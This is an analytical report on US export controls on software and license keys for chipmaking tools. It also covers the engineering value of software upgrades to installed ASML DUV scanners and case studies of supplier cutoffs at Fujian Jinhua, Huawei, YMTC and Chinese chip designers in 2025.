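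Matching the numbers does not work for chipmaking equipment, since the software for 3B992 equipment is in 3D991, not 3D992.

A software key for an advanced etch tool in 3B001.c best fits 3D002, because the key's purpose is to let the factory operate the tool, not to design or build one. Classifying the key under 3D992 by mistake would seldom change whether an export license is needed, since both entries require one for every customer in China.

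The choice matters more for advanced tools whose operating software appears to be unlisted, such as some single-wafer cleaning tools. Suppose a factory that makes only older chips and is not on the Entity List already has such a tool. The vendor can send the key without an export license if it unlocks the software, but needs a license if it unlocks the hardware, because paragraph (b) requires the "same level of authorization" for the key as for the hardware.

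On the second reading, the vendor could send this factory a new version of the operating software but not the key to run it. BIS probably did not intend that, but the wording allows it. A vendor could argue that its key unlocks the software, since it licenses the software separately from the machine. BIS could answer that the machine cannot run without the key.

The text of paragraph (b) also differs from BIS's explanation. The text puts a key under the same entry as the "software or hardware" it unlocks, and omits the switch from a hardware entry to a software entry. Read literally, it would place a key for a 3B001 tool in 3B001 too. Until BIS clarifies this, the safest course for a vendor is to apply the stricter of the hardware and software requirements.

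### A clarification or a new control?

The Bureau of Industry and Security calls paragraph (b) a clarification of what section 734.19 was meant to cover. The bureau wanted to help exporters understand which items it controls and to prevent unauthorized access to controlled software and hardware. The only product it singled out was design software, which the US government briefly cut off from China in 2025. It did not specifically mention keys for chipmaking tools.

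Law firms disagreed about how much had changed. Wilson Sonsini, ArentFox Schiff and Barnes & Thornburg followed BIS in using the word "clarification" or "clarify". Friedman and O'Casey (2024), of Holland & Knight, listed software keys among the items on which BIS was "adding controls". WilmerHale wrote that the rule expanded the old restrictions on access information, and that each time a vendor supplied a key, this would now count as exporting its software "anew".

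The disagreement matters most for keys that vendors sent before December 2, 2024. Suppose a vendor renewed a key for a company on the Entity List in 2023 without an export license. The vendor may have broken the law if BIS only clarified an existing requirement, but did not violate section 734.19 if paragraph (b) created a new one. The immediate compliance date fits BIS's view, since exporters need no extra time to follow a rule that already binds them.

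The older rules give BIS's position some support. Export license requirements for companies on the Entity List usually cover all software under US jurisdiction, and some keys are programs. The encryption guidance of 2000 also controlled software that activated a product's dormant functions.

I find the case for a new control stronger, at least for ordinary license keys. The old section applied to encrypted material and required knowledge of an unauthorized release, while paragraph (b) applies to unencrypted programs and to machines and has no knowledge requirement. BIS acknowledged that the old text did not address these keys. The encryption guidance covered one category of products and mostly dealt with new functions rather than renewals.

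WilmerHale's description still slightly overstates the rule. Paragraph (b) requires authorization for the key, but it does not state that the vendor exports the underlying software again. For most renewals, this makes no practical difference. The firm's statement about all products that rely on keys should also include the exception in Note 2.

The paragraph applies to keys for any software or hardware under US export rules, not only to chipmaking or China. Barnes & Thornburg points to Russia and Belarus, where many kinds of software need an export license, including some EAR99 programs. A vendor with customers there may need a license to renew a program that would be free of controls almost anywhere else.

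### Comments on the rule

BIS asked the public whether paragraph (b) described the treatment of keys effectively, and whether the regulations should cover other kinds of keys and access controls. It also asked how keys that allow or renew use relate to keys that unlock features. Comments were originally due by January 31, 2025, but BIS extended the deadline in its January rule. The rule's docket, BIS-2024-0028, listed 13 comments by mid-March 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024).

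The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents most of the US chip industry, filed a comment on the December rule on February 28, 2025. Two weeks later it filed another on the January rule, *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025). Its first request about the December controls concerned entry 3D992.b, where it believed BIS had mistakenly left out the words "specially designed". The association also asked BIS to publish answers to frequently asked questions quickly, because technical details in the January rule were still unclear.

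When BIS issued the December rule, it was still reviewing comments on three earlier rules, two from October 2023 and one from April 2024. It promised to answer the new comments together with those, "as needed", in a later rule. BIS does not appear to have published an answer on software keys yet. Vendors still have no official example of a key for a chipmaking tool, or of a dormant function that moves such a tool into a stricter entry.

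## Engineering evidence on what software adds to an installed tool

Software affects how accurately a scanner places each pattern, how many wafers it exposes per hour, and how well the mask compensates for distortions of the light. A software update does not change the lens or light source, which determine the finest pattern the scanner can print in one exposure. Most public data on the gains from software come from ASML, which has an interest in presenting its upgrades favorably and often sells new software together with new parts.

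ASML's NXT:1980 series machines matter most for China. OODA Loop's *China boosts AI chip output by upgrading older ASML machines* reports that Chinese factories rely on them to make 7-nanometer AI chips because US and Dutch controls keep ASML's most advanced DUV scanners out of the country.

### Resolution and multipatterning

The formula that the Bureau of Industry and Security uses for the smallest printable feature is a version of the Rayleigh criterion. Besides the wavelength and the aperture, it contains a factor called k1, which, as ASML's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) explains, covers optical and process optimizations, such as the angle of the light and the design of the mask. For evenly repeating lines, physics prevents k1 from falling below 0.25 in a single exposure, and BIS uses that value. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* gives a wavelength of 193 nanometers and an aperture of 1.35,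 so the limit is:

0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nanometers

In production, the same machine reaches 38 nanometers for lines running in one direction and 40 nanometers with a more versatile arrangement of the light. The 38-nanometer figure corresponds to a k1 of about 0.27, so even perfect software could make the finest lines only about 2 nanometers narrower.

The newer NXT:2050i has the same aperture, which ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i* calls the highest in the industry. It also uses the same kind of light, so it cannot print finer lines than the older machine in one exposure. Its advantages are better overlay and higher speed, both of which toolmakers can also improve on machines already installed.

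The 36 nanometers are the width of one line. The gap beside it is equally wide, so the pattern repeats about every 72 nanometers. The tightest wiring on a 7-nanometer chip repeats about every 40 nanometers. ("7-nanometer" is the name of a chip generation, not a measurement.) One DUV exposure cannot print that wiring, but two can if each prints every other line, so that the lines in each exposure repeat every 80 nanometers.

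The second set of lines then has to land exactly midway between the lines of the first. If the lines and gaps are each meant to be 20 nanometers wide and the second exposure lands 2 nanometers off-center, the gaps become 18 and 22 nanometers. That error is a tenth of the intended gap, though it would hardly matter on an older chip. Overlay therefore becomes the limit once a factory has split its patterns.

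Factories can avoid part of the problem with self-aligned patterning. They print one set of lines, coat the sides with a thin film and remove the original lines, which leaves two lines for each one printed. The film's thickness sets much of the spacing, so the factory depends more on its deposition and etch tools. But it still needs more exposures to cut the lines to length and connect them to other layers, and those exposures have to line up with the existing pattern.

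### Overlay correction

Overlay on ASML's best immersion scanners improved from 3 nanometers on the NXT:1950i to 1.4 on the NXT:2000i and 1 on the NXT:2050i, according to Raaijmakers's (2021) report on a talk by ASML's Bart Paarhuis. The last improvement involved a more accurate wafer stage (the moving table that carries the wafer), a better lens, a new wafer handler and many software changes.

One of the improvements came from a software model of the pellicle, a very thin foil that protects the mask from dust. When the mask accelerates, air pressure bends the foil, and the light typically lands 0.5 to 1 nanometer off target on the wafer. ASML's model uses the known path of the mask to predict the bending, and the scanner corrects each exposure as it happens. The model predicts the necessary correction to within 0.1 to 0.2 nanometers.

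A Chinese factory might gain less from this model, because ASML noticed the error when it matched DUV layers to EUV layers, and China has no EUV machines from ASML. Two layers printed on similar DUV scanners, with similar foils and the same scanning path, probably share much of the error, so part of it would cancel out.

Heat causes another predictable error. The mask absorbs light during production, warms up and bulges into a barrel shape. *Reticle heating feed-forward control (RHC2) on NXT:1980Di immersion scanner* (Weichselbaum, Jongen and colleagues, 2017) describes a cooling system that removes most of the temperature change. Before each wafer, sensors read marks around the edge of the mask to measure how far it has deformed. A model then predicts how the mask will go on deforming during the exposures, and adjustable lens elements compensate. The new version improved the model, but it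 needs the cooling, sensors and adjustable lens elements to work. An earlier heating correction that ASML sold for the NXT:1950i came with a new temperature sensor (ASML, 2011).

Software is less useful against vibration. The wafer stage accelerates so hard that the whole machine shakes slightly, which causes overlay errors. ASML cut these errors by more than half on the NXT:2050i with a stiffer stage and built-in damping, which are hardware changes that a software update cannot provide.

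Nikon's CDU Master program is perhaps the clearest example of software improving existing hardware, though it controls line width rather than overlay. It adjusts light dose and focus together to make line widths more uniform across the wafer. On the S621D immersion scanner, it reduced the variation by more than 50 percent, to 0.6 or 0.7 nanometers depending on the measurement, according to Nikon's *Enabling 193 nm Immersion Extension with Computational Lithography Solutions*.

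ASML specifies the NXT:1980Di's single-machine overlay at 1.6 nanometers or better, so a good software correction could plausibly bring its overlay below the 1.5-nanometer threshold for the strictest US controls.

### Throughput upgrades

The best-documented speed upgrade for installed scanners is the package that ASML introduced in 2011 for the NXT:1950i. It raised output from 175 to 200 wafers an hour with 125 exposures on each wafer, or to 230 with 96 exposures. Semiconductor Digest reported that the package combined software with hardware, including a stiffer positioning module and an immersion hood, which holds the water under the lens. ASML did not specify in its announcement how much each contributed, so the full 14 percent gain cannot be credited to software.

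Later upgrades followed the same pattern. ASML stated that it could bring every NXT:1970Ci in the field up to the performance of the NXT:1980Di, and offered an extra alignment sensor to improve overlay further. In *DUV lithography systems*, ASML claims that enhancement packages can upgrade any NXT machine to the latest technology. heise online's *Lithography systems* describes ASML's paid upgrades as replacing modules in older machines, which suggests that parts account for much of what customers buy.

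Changing settings alone can make a scanner somewhat faster. Paarhuis told his audience that "increasing throughput is quite easy" because engineers can shorten the time the scanner spends bringing wafers to the right temperature or taking sensor measurements. But this makes overlay and focus worse, so customers don't want it.

ASML avoided this trade-off on the NXT:2050i by scanning alignment marks faster and planning a better route between them. The older NXT:2000i could check 28 marks per wafer at 275 wafers an hour. At 295 an hour, there would have been time for only 20. ASML's changes raised the number to 55. Route planning is a software task, though the faster scans may also have depended on the machine's new parts.

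The link between overlay and speed weakens the US rule's distinction between them, because a factory with better overlay can measure less and therefore run faster, if it has access to the settings.

### What a 1 percent gain is worth

At 275 wafers an hour, a scanner spends about 13 seconds on each wafer, so saving slightly more than a tenth of a second per wafer is enough to exceed the 1 percent limit.

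To see what this means in finished wafers, assume that the scanner runs 7,000 hours a year and that each finished wafer needs 30 exposures on this type of machine:

275 × 7,000 × 0.01 ÷ 30 ≈ 640 more finished wafers a year

The speed is realistic, since Raaijmakers gives 275 wafers an hour for the NXT:2000i and the NXT:1980Di can match that. The figure for operating hours is a cautious estimate. ASML puts the NXT:1980Di's uptime above 97 percent, or about 8,500 hours a year, although an available machine is not always in use. ASML also reports that its latest NXT machines can process more than 6,000 wafers a day. Using 6,000 wafers a day for 365 days, instead of the hourly speed and yearly hours, gives 730 more finished wafers.

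The number of exposures is the least certain figure. Raaijmakers mentions a total of about 60 layers for a whole chip, but factories print the less critical layers on simpler machines, while multipatterned layers need several immersion exposures each. With 60 exposures instead of 30, the gain falls to 320 wafers.

Larger upgrades are easier to judge when compared with the purchase of another scanner. The table uses the original assumptions throughout.

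| Speed gain | Example | More finished wafers per scanner per year | Upgraded scanners that together add the capacity of one more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Limit in the US rule | 640 | 100 |
| 5% | Average productivity gain over 12 months that ASML reports for its latest immersion machines | 3,200 | 20 |
| 7% | NXT:2050i compared with NXT:2000i | 4,700 | 14 |
| 14% | Field upgrade of 2011 | 9,200 | 7 |

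A single 1 percent update is therefore worth little to a factory with ten scanners. The limit matters because it also blocks larger upgrade packages. A 14 percent upgrade across 70 machines would add as much capacity as about ten more machines.

All these figures assume that lithography is the factory's bottleneck. If wafers are already waiting for etch tools, a faster scanner only makes the queue longer. A factory also has less need to speed up an old scanner if it can buy another, and Reuters reported that Chinese chipmakers were still buying many less advanced DUV machines in July 2026. Extra speed is worth most on restricted models such as the NXT:2000i, which the factory cannot easily replace.

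### How computational lithography works

Computational lithography improves the printed pattern without changing the scanner. Light spreads out as it passes through the fine openings of a mask, a problem ASML compares to drawing a fine line with a broad watercolor brush. As a result, square corners print rounded, lines end too early, and a line among close neighbors prints at a different width from an isolated one.

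Optical proximity correction software starts with a model of the scanner, the light-sensitive coating and the later process steps, and simulates what a given mask would print. It compares the result with the intended design and moves the edges of the mask pattern to reduce the difference. It may widen the end of a line, for example, or add tiny bars beside an isolated line that are too small to print but improve the line's image. The program repeats the simulation until the predicted pattern is close enough to the design. Inverse lithography works backward from the desired pattern to calculate the mask that would produce it, often with curved shapes that no engineer would draw. Other programs search for "hotspots", places where the pattern is likely to fail if the dose or focus drifts.

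Many programs optimize the light source together with the mask. The NXT:1980Di has an adjustable illuminator, so a factory can load a new illumination setting and use it with the new mask. This requires no new hardware in the scanner, which makes it the strongest case of software adding to an installed machine.

The model has to match the particular process, however. Engineers calibrate it by printing test patterns and measuring them. If they change the coating, the etch step or the scanner settings, the old model becomes less accurate. A vendor's program is much less useful in a factory without good local measurements than in an experienced one.

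Customers use the software mainly in research and development, before mass production starts. Once a factory has its masks, it can keep printing from them for years without running the software again, so losing the software would first affect the next chip design or the next process.

Factories use ASML's process control software throughout production to correct each exposure based on measurements of earlier wafers. ASML says its scanners could not make the small features of advanced chips without its system and process control software. A factory that lost this feedback could still expose wafers, but it would have more difficulty correcting drift in the process.

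### From scanner performance to yield

The published scanner data do not show yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. ASML's best overlay result for the NXT:2050i, 0.7 to 0.8 nanometers, came from tests that typically used twelve wafers on the same scanner. Wafers in a factory have gone through deposition, etching and heating, which stretch and bend them, and they often pass through several scanners. For the NXT:1980Di, ASML's overlay figure rises from 1.6 nanometers on one machine to 2.5 when different machines print the layers.

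Overlay is also only part of the error. The edges of the printed shapes must end up in the right place, and their position depends on line width too. Dust, uneven films and poor etching can ruin a chip whose layers line up perfectly.

Small differences in loss per step compound quickly. If each of 30 critical exposures independently spoils 1 percent of the chips, about 74 percent survive all 30. At 2 percent per exposure, only about 55 percent survive. Outsiders would need to know the loss at every step to predict how an overlay update would affect yield, and factories keep those numbers secret.

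Low yields in China do not prove that the software controls work. Intel had full access to its suppliers, yet Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking* notes that it struggled badly with multipatterning at its 10-nanometer generation. CSIS attributes SMIC's 7-nanometer chips to multipatterning on DUV scanners, so SMIC did get usable chips from this equipment, at a cost that outsiders can only estimate.

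### What keeps running without the vendor

A scanner does not normally stop working the day it loses its vendor's support. Its control software runs on computers at the machine. Under a perpetual license, that software stays usable even if the factory disconnects the machine from outside networks, as do saved recipes, existing masks and earlier correction settings. The main exceptions are software with an expiring key and software that needs regular permission from the vendor's server.

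Some maintenance is automatic. The NXT:1980Di measures distortions in its own lens, corrects for heating during production and cleans particles off its wafer table without an operator. These functions slow the machine's decline, but they cannot replace worn parts. After a major part fails, engineers have to install a new one and recalibrate the machine around it, which may require diagnostic software that the vendor does not share.

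The light source is one of two major component groups in which China lags, according to The Next Web's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*. Japan's Gigaphoton and ASML's subsidiary Cymer dominate the market. A Chinese company has supplied light sources for older machines, but stable operation at high power is difficult.

About 95 percent of the systems ASML sold in the past 30 years are still in use, but many of them had decades of spare parts and service. ASML's experience with the PAS 5500, a scanner family from the early 1990s, is a better guide to how old machines decay. Electronic components became obsolete, suppliers stopped supporting their parts and experienced engineers retired. To keep the machines running until at least 2035, ASML had to redesign circuit boards, recover lost documentation and even reverse-engineer its own products. A Chinese factory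 would have to do the same work without the original designs, though probably not for years.

Software problems build up differently. A bug that never appears in the current process does no harm, and engineers can often work around a known one. But new products bring new materials, tighter tolerances and combinations of settings that nobody has tested on the old version. A factory that keeps making the same 28-nanometer chip could therefore go a long time without updates, much longer than one trying to move from 7 to 5 nanometers.

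There appear to be no public measurements of how fast an immersion scanner's overlay accuracy or uptime declines without vendor service, so it is impossible to say when losing support would start to reduce output.

### Remote shutdown

In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that ASML and Taiwan's TSMC had ways to disable their most advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded Taiwan. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could do this remotely. The report concerned EUV machines, so it is not evidence that ASML can switch off DUV scanners in Chinese factories.

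A similar remote shutdown function is technically possible in DUV machines, but the machine would need a network connection to receive the command. A factory that feared a shutdown could disconnect the scanner from the network, but it would lose remote diagnostics. An expiring software key works even on a disconnected machine, because the machine's own clock can enforce the expiry date. Withholding a renewal is therefore a more reliable way to stop a tool than sending a remote command, provided that the vendor built in an expiry date before delivery.

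### Upgrades by third parties

In late 2025, the Financial Times reported that several Chinese factories, including SMIC's, had also been upgrading older immersion scanners without ASML. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* summarizes the findings. The factories obtained wafer stages, optical elements, sensors and control subsystems on secondary markets, including some parts from dismantled machines outside China. Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, installed and calibrated the parts.

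Fudzilla reported that ASML may maintain the machines but may not improve their overlay or raise their throughput by more than 1 percent. The company responded that it follows the law and does not support upgrades beyond the legal limits.

The reported choice of parts makes engineering sense. ASML's results show that a stiffer stage and better sensors improve overlay, and both are physical parts that engineers can move from one scanner to another. The control software is harder to transfer because it has to account for the mass and stiffness of the stage it moves. The engineers presumably need either the software from a machine with the same stage or a way to adapt what they have, which may be why the factories bought control subsystems along with the mechanical parts.

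People familiar with the work told the Financial Times that the upgrades had eased some of the cost and yield penalties of multipatterning, but it is unclear by how much. Tom's Hardware's account contains no measured improvement in overlay or speed, and the factories have good reasons not to publish one. The reports are credible evidence that third parties can do some of this work, but only weak evidence that their upgrades can match ASML's.

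A report of a less successful attempt is even harder to verify. TrendForce (2025) relayed anonymous sources' claim that Chinese engineers damaged an ASML DUV machine while trying to reverse-engineer it and had to ask ASML for help. They were reportedly trying to copy the technology, which requires taking apart more of the machine than an upgrade does.

Chipmakers can improve older equipment only so far, as Liu (2026) noted in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*. A rebuilt NXT:1980Di may approach the overlay and speed of a newer immersion scanner, but it will still have a numerical aperture of 1.35 and use 193-nanometer light. Its owner will still need several exposures for patterns that an EUV machine can print in one.

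## Cases where suppliers cut off support or software

Four times since 2018, US export restrictions have suddenly cut Chinese companies off from outside support or software that they used to make or design chips. These cutoffs are natural experiments on how much such companies depend on their suppliers. They are rough ones, because other things changed for each company in the same months and because two of the four involved chip-design software, which is very different from the software inside a factory tool.

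| Company | Start | What it lost | Its position at the time | What else changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fujian Jinhua | October 2018 | American tools, parts and service staff | Memory factory in trial production | Technology partner withdrew; US criminal charges |
| Huawei | May 2019 | Updates, support and renewals for American design software | Experienced chip designer | Lost its main chip manufacturer in 2020 |
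| YMTC | October 2022 | American service staff and tool upgrades | Memory factory in full operation | Slump in memory prices; Entity List from December 2022 |
| Chinese customers of Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens | May 2025 | Sales of design software and access to it | Chip designers with projects under way | US-China trade talks; the cutoff ended in July |

### Fujian Jinhua

The Chinese government set up Fujian Jinhua in 2016 to make DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. DW's *US bans sales to Fujian Jinhua* reports that the company relied on Taiwan's United Microelectronics (UMC) for technology and bought its equipment mainly from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.

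The Commerce Department put Jinhua on the Entity List on October 30, 2018. In *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018), the department argued that Jinhua was about to complete a large amount of DRAM capacity, probably with American-origin technology, and that this threatened the long-term viability of American suppliers.

Jinhua had started trial production that year, and its $5.65 billion factory was nearly finished. According to the South China Morning Post, the listing immediately cut the company off from its American suppliers. The toolmakers' engineers left the site. Jinhua's suppliers needed an export license for any American machine, spare part or program, and BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial.

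Trial production is about the worst time for a chip factory to lose its suppliers. Engineers have to install and calibrate each tool, show that it performs as promised, and then develop recipes and adjust them over many batches of wafers until enough chips work. The toolmakers' staff do much of this alongside the factory's own. At this stage the factory has no stable process, and it may still be waiting for some of its machines. Linley Gwennap, a chip analyst quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. restricts exports to Chinese semiconductor firm Fujian Jinhua*, called it "pretty much impossible" to build a leading-edge factory without equipment from these American companies.

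Three months later, the Financial Times reported, citing two people close to the matter, that Jinhua could not import the parts and tools it needed. TechPowerUp, which relayed the report, inferred that the company might leave the DRAM market. The report is thin evidence for such a well-known case, because it relies on anonymous sources and gives no figures for wafers or yield. Jinhua's later output is also poorly documented, so it is hard to say when, or how far, the factory recovered.

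UMC also suspended its joint development work with Jinhua within days of the listing. This deprived the factory of its main source of DRAM technology, so Jinhua might have failed even if every American engineer had stayed. US prosecutors then indicted UMC and Jinhua for stealing trade secrets from the American memory maker Micron. AnandTech's *U.S. Government Indicts Chinese DRAM Maker JHICC on Industrial Espionage* recounts that Micron had sued them in December 2017, and that they had sued Micron in Fujian for patent infringement. A US court acquitted Jinhua in 2024, too late to help the original project.

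CXMT, another Chinese DRAM maker founded in 2016, is a rough comparison. It was still off the Entity List in 2025 and could buy American tools for years after Jinhua lost them. It started production in 2019 and has since listed its shares in Shanghai. The contrast fits the view that losing access to its suppliers decided Jinhua's fate, though CXMT also had a different source of technology and did not lose a partner like UMC.

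Cutting off Jinhua cost the suppliers little. KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, told investors that he expected no financial impact in 2018 or 2019. Missing software updates probably mattered less to Jinhua than its other problems, because much of its factory had never worked properly.

### Huawei's loss of design software

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. Huawei designs its own chips for phones, networks and AI, and like most chip designers it used design software from Synopsys and Cadence, the two American companies that lead that market. After the listing, those companies needed an export license to send Huawei updates, provide technical support or renew its software licenses.

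Huawei kept the design software already on its computers. But vendors usually sell this software for a fixed term, so Huawei could lawfully use it only until the term ended. After that, it needed a renewal, a Chinese replacement or a forged key.

Updates matter more for design software than for most tools in a factory. A design program has to follow the rules of the process used to make the chip, such as how close two wires may be, and those rules change with every new generation. An old version can still produce designs for an old process, but it becomes much less useful when the customer wants to move to the next one.

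Huawei did not immediately stop introducing new chips after the listing. In October 2020, 17 months later, it introduced the Kirin 9000, a phone processor that Taiwan's TSMC made on its 5-nanometer process, then the most advanced in production. Such a chip takes years to design, so Huawei had presumably done much of the work before it lost its software updates.

By then, a far larger restriction made it hard to tell how losing the software had affected Huawei. In May 2020, BIS required foreign chipmakers to get an export license before using American equipment to make Huawei-designed chips. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. Huawei kept launching phones with stockpiled Kirin 9000 chips, but it released no new advanced processor for almost three years, mainly because it had no manufacturer to produce one.

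In late February 2023, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu (Xu Zhijun), told an internal meeting that the company had replaced American design tools for chips "above 14nm", meaning older chips with larger features, and would finish testing the replacements that year. BNN Bloomberg took the claim to include 14 nanometers itself. Huawei had developed the tools with Chinese partners. According to China Daily, Xu added that Huawei had replaced 78 software tools affected by the US ban, enough to keep its research and development going. The 78 are probably not all chip design programs, because Huawei was also replacing tools for developing hardware and software.

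On this account, recovery took nearly four years and was still incomplete. Smartphones first used 14-nanometer chips in the mid-2010s, and Techzine's *Huawei makes breakthroughs in design tools for 14nm chips* noted that experts did not consider China's design software companies globally competitive. Xu also made the claim before the tests were complete, and Huawei had every reason to show customers and the US government that the ban had failed.

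Huawei's next advanced processor makes the claim harder to interpret. In August 2023, the company began selling a phone with a 7-nanometer processor made by SMIC. Tools for 14 nanometers and above would not have been enough to design it. Huawei must have either had better Chinese tools than Xu described or kept using foreign ones, and the second seems more likely for at least part of the work. Either way, the loss of updates and renewals did not stop an experienced design team from finishing an advanced chip four years later. The loss may well have made the work slower and more expensive, but Huawei has published nothing that shows by how much.

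### YMTC after October 2022

Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), based in Wuhan, makes NAND flash, the memory that stores data in phones and solid-state drives. When the US imposed the October 2022 controls, YMTC's factory was already in mass production, and the company had just introduced chips with more than 200 layers of memory cells. The new limit on US persons applied to the production of NAND chips with 128 layers or more, so it covered YMTC's best products.

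American toolmakers began withdrawing staff from Chinese plants within days, starting on October 12, according to Han and Ke's *Major US fab toolmakers withdrawing staff from China plants*. The Wall Street Journal reported that KLA and Lam Research withdrew dozens of support staff from YMTC and paused upgrades of its tools, according to a summary in SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker*. S&P Global noted that KLA had stopped servicing all Chinese production lines for advanced chips. YMTC also let some core employees with US citizenship resign to avoid violating the rules, according to TrendForce's *If U.S. Intensifies Sanctions* (2022).

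YMTC's production lines did not stop. TTNews' *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory* reported that one person familiar with the matter expected the company to keep some of them running with stockpiled parts. BIS had put YMTC on its "unverified list", which makes exports to a company more difficult, at the same time as it issued the new rules, so it was unclear even then which restriction had caused the withdrawal. In December 2022, BIS moved YMTC to the Entity List, after which its suppliers needed an export license for American parts and software too.

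Many observers expected YMTC to fall behind, and TrendForce warned that its attempt to catch up with foreign rivals might "fizzle". The best evidence of what happened instead is the prospectus its parent company published in August 2026, when it applied to list its shares in Shanghai. The figures below are those reported in *长存控股第一季度净利润超300亿元，研发费用率低于行业均值* (郑, 2026), except for the 2024 margin, which comes from TrendForce.

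| Period | Revenue (billion yuan) | Net profit (billion yuan) | Gross margin | Factory utilization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 18.7 | −19.2 | 5.5% | 94.4% |
| 2024 | 45.2 | 6.8 | 32.5% | – |
| 2025 | 63.2 | 14.2 | 35.3% | 97.9% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 47.0 | 33.4 | 76.8% | 98.0% |

In 2023, its first full year without American support, YMTC's loss exceeded its revenue, though the company seems to have recovered in about a year. It is unclear how much of the loss the withdrawal caused, because memory prices were also at the bottom of a severe slump in which the whole industry lost money. YMTC's gross profit was about 1 billion yuan and its research spending 4.3 billion, so most of the loss came from other items. These might include write-downs of unsold memory, which every producer suffered, or of production lines that YMTC could no longer finish equipping. Only write-downs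 of the production lines would be a result of the export controls.

Utilization is a better measure because it does not depend on prices. A factory that could not keep its tools running is unlikely to have used 94 percent of its capacity in 2023, when, according to 周 (2026) in *长存控股闯关IPO*, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron were sharply cutting their investment in NAND. The figure is strong evidence against a collapse, but weaker evidence that the withdrawal did no harm. The published series starts in 2023, so it cannot be compared with utilization before the withdrawal. A company can also report high utilization with fewer tools if it takes broken or half-installed ones out of its official capacity. Finally, utilization counts the wafers that go through the factory, but a lack of expert tuning would probably show first in the share of working chips on them.

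The profits of 2026 have little to do with tools at all. Revenue in the first quarter was 2.98 times the quarterly average for 2025, but the average price of YMTC's flash products had risen to 2.73 times its 2025 level. If all the revenue came from flash:

2.98 ÷ 2.73 ≈ 1.09

The company was therefore selling only about 9 percent more than in an average quarter of 2025. Demand for AI data centers accounted for the rest.

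Over the longer run, though, YMTC grew. It shipped 14 percent of the world's NAND flash in the second quarter of 2026, behind Samsung with 25 percent and SK Hynix with 22, according to China Daily's *Memory chipmaker passes IPO coaching review* (2026). This was its first time in the top three, but it ranked only fifth by revenue because it sells mostly consumer products and relatively few of the expensive drives that data centers buy. It also continued its development work, introducing a new generation of its chip architecture in 2024, two years after the engineers left.

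YMTC achieved this partly with new tools. Between 2023 and March 2026, its parent spent about 96 billion yuan in cash, or roughly 30 billion a year, on buildings, equipment and other long-term assets. Total output therefore does not show whether the tools installed before October 2022 kept running well or whether YMTC replaced the ones it could not maintain.

More and more of the new equipment is Chinese. *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab* (Wang, 2026) reports that YMTC plans to buy up to 70 percent of the tools for its fourth factory from domestic suppliers, a much higher share than in its existing operations. YMTC is also gathering suppliers around its factories. DIGITIMES's *YMTC builds China chip supply chain around Wuhan fabs* (2026) counted 17 semiconductor companies that had signed projects there, together worth more than 6 billion yuan.

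The 70 percent is a plan for a new factory, so it does not show how much foreign equipment YMTC has already replaced in its old ones. The figure is also more meaningful if it is a share of spending rather than of machines, because a factory can buy many cheap domestic cleaning tools for the price of one imported lithography machine. Li (2026) writes in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* that advanced NAND still depends on foreign equipment. The prospectus supports this. It lists the risk that changes in trade policy could disrupt purchases of key machines and spare parts, though it ranks this below the need for constant heavy investment and falling prices.

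YMTC kept producing through the cutoff and still needed foreign suppliers four years later. American policymakers could reasonably call that dependence leverage, but they have not been able to use it to reduce YMTC's output.

### The design software cutoff of 2025

In May 2025, the US government cut off the whole Chinese market from American chip design software. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did this by letter. BIS can write to a single company and require it to get a license for certain exports, without publishing a rule.

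Cadence received its letter on May 23. According to a regulatory filing quoted by TipRanks, the company needed an export license for design software in entry 3D991, and for the related technology in 3E991, whenever a party to the transaction was in China or was a Chinese "military end user" anywhere. The requirement applied regardless of whether the customer was on the Entity List or how advanced its chips were. Read literally, it also covered the Chinese offices of foreign chip companies.

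Synopsys received its letter six days later, on May 29. On an earnings call the day the news broke, its chief executive had denied receiving one, and the company had kept its financial forecast for the year. Wccftech's *Trump Administration Removes Chip Design Software Restrictions On China* reports that Synopsys then suspended the forecast while it assessed the letter's financial impact. Siemens, the third large supplier, came under similar restrictions. A Chinese company that used programs from all three could therefore have lost access to them on different days.

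The vendors did not publish what they cut off or when. Reuters reported on May 30 that Synopsys had told its staff in China to stop sales and services and to take no new orders. Caixin Global (2025) describes all three companies as suspending both sales and access to technology. When the restrictions ended, Cadence and Synopsys said they were "restoring" or working to "restore" access, so they must have withdrawn something from existing customers as well as turning away new ones. Downloads and online support are the most likely candidates, because a vendor can close a customer's account within hours.

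Under the December 2024 rule, the vendors could no longer send renewal keys to China without an export license. A key already on a customer's own license server would normally work until it expired, so the number of customers whose keys ran out during the cutoff depends on how long the keys lasted. The cutoff was short, as BIS withdrew the restrictions on July 2, 40 days after Cadence's letter and 34 days after Synopsys's.

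Suppose a vendor's keys last three years and expire at an even rate. About 4 percent of them would expire in 40 days:

40 ÷ 1,095 ≈ 0.037

If keys last one year, 11 percent of customers would have had theirs expire during the cutoff. Most customers could probably have kept running their programs throughout if they didn't need support or a new version. Some of those whose keys expired could have waited a few weeks, but a company about to send a finished design to the factory might have missed its production slot.

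The government ended the cutoff for diplomatic reasons. US and Chinese officials met in London in June, and on June 27 China's commerce ministry described a framework in which the United States would cancel restrictive measures and China would review export applications. Trivium China (2025), a research firm, had thought from the start that the ban looked like a negotiating tactic, because keeping it would have been disproportionately disruptive for Chinese chip designers. If so, the US government was using software access as leverage in trade talks, and the ban's effect on China's chips was secondary.

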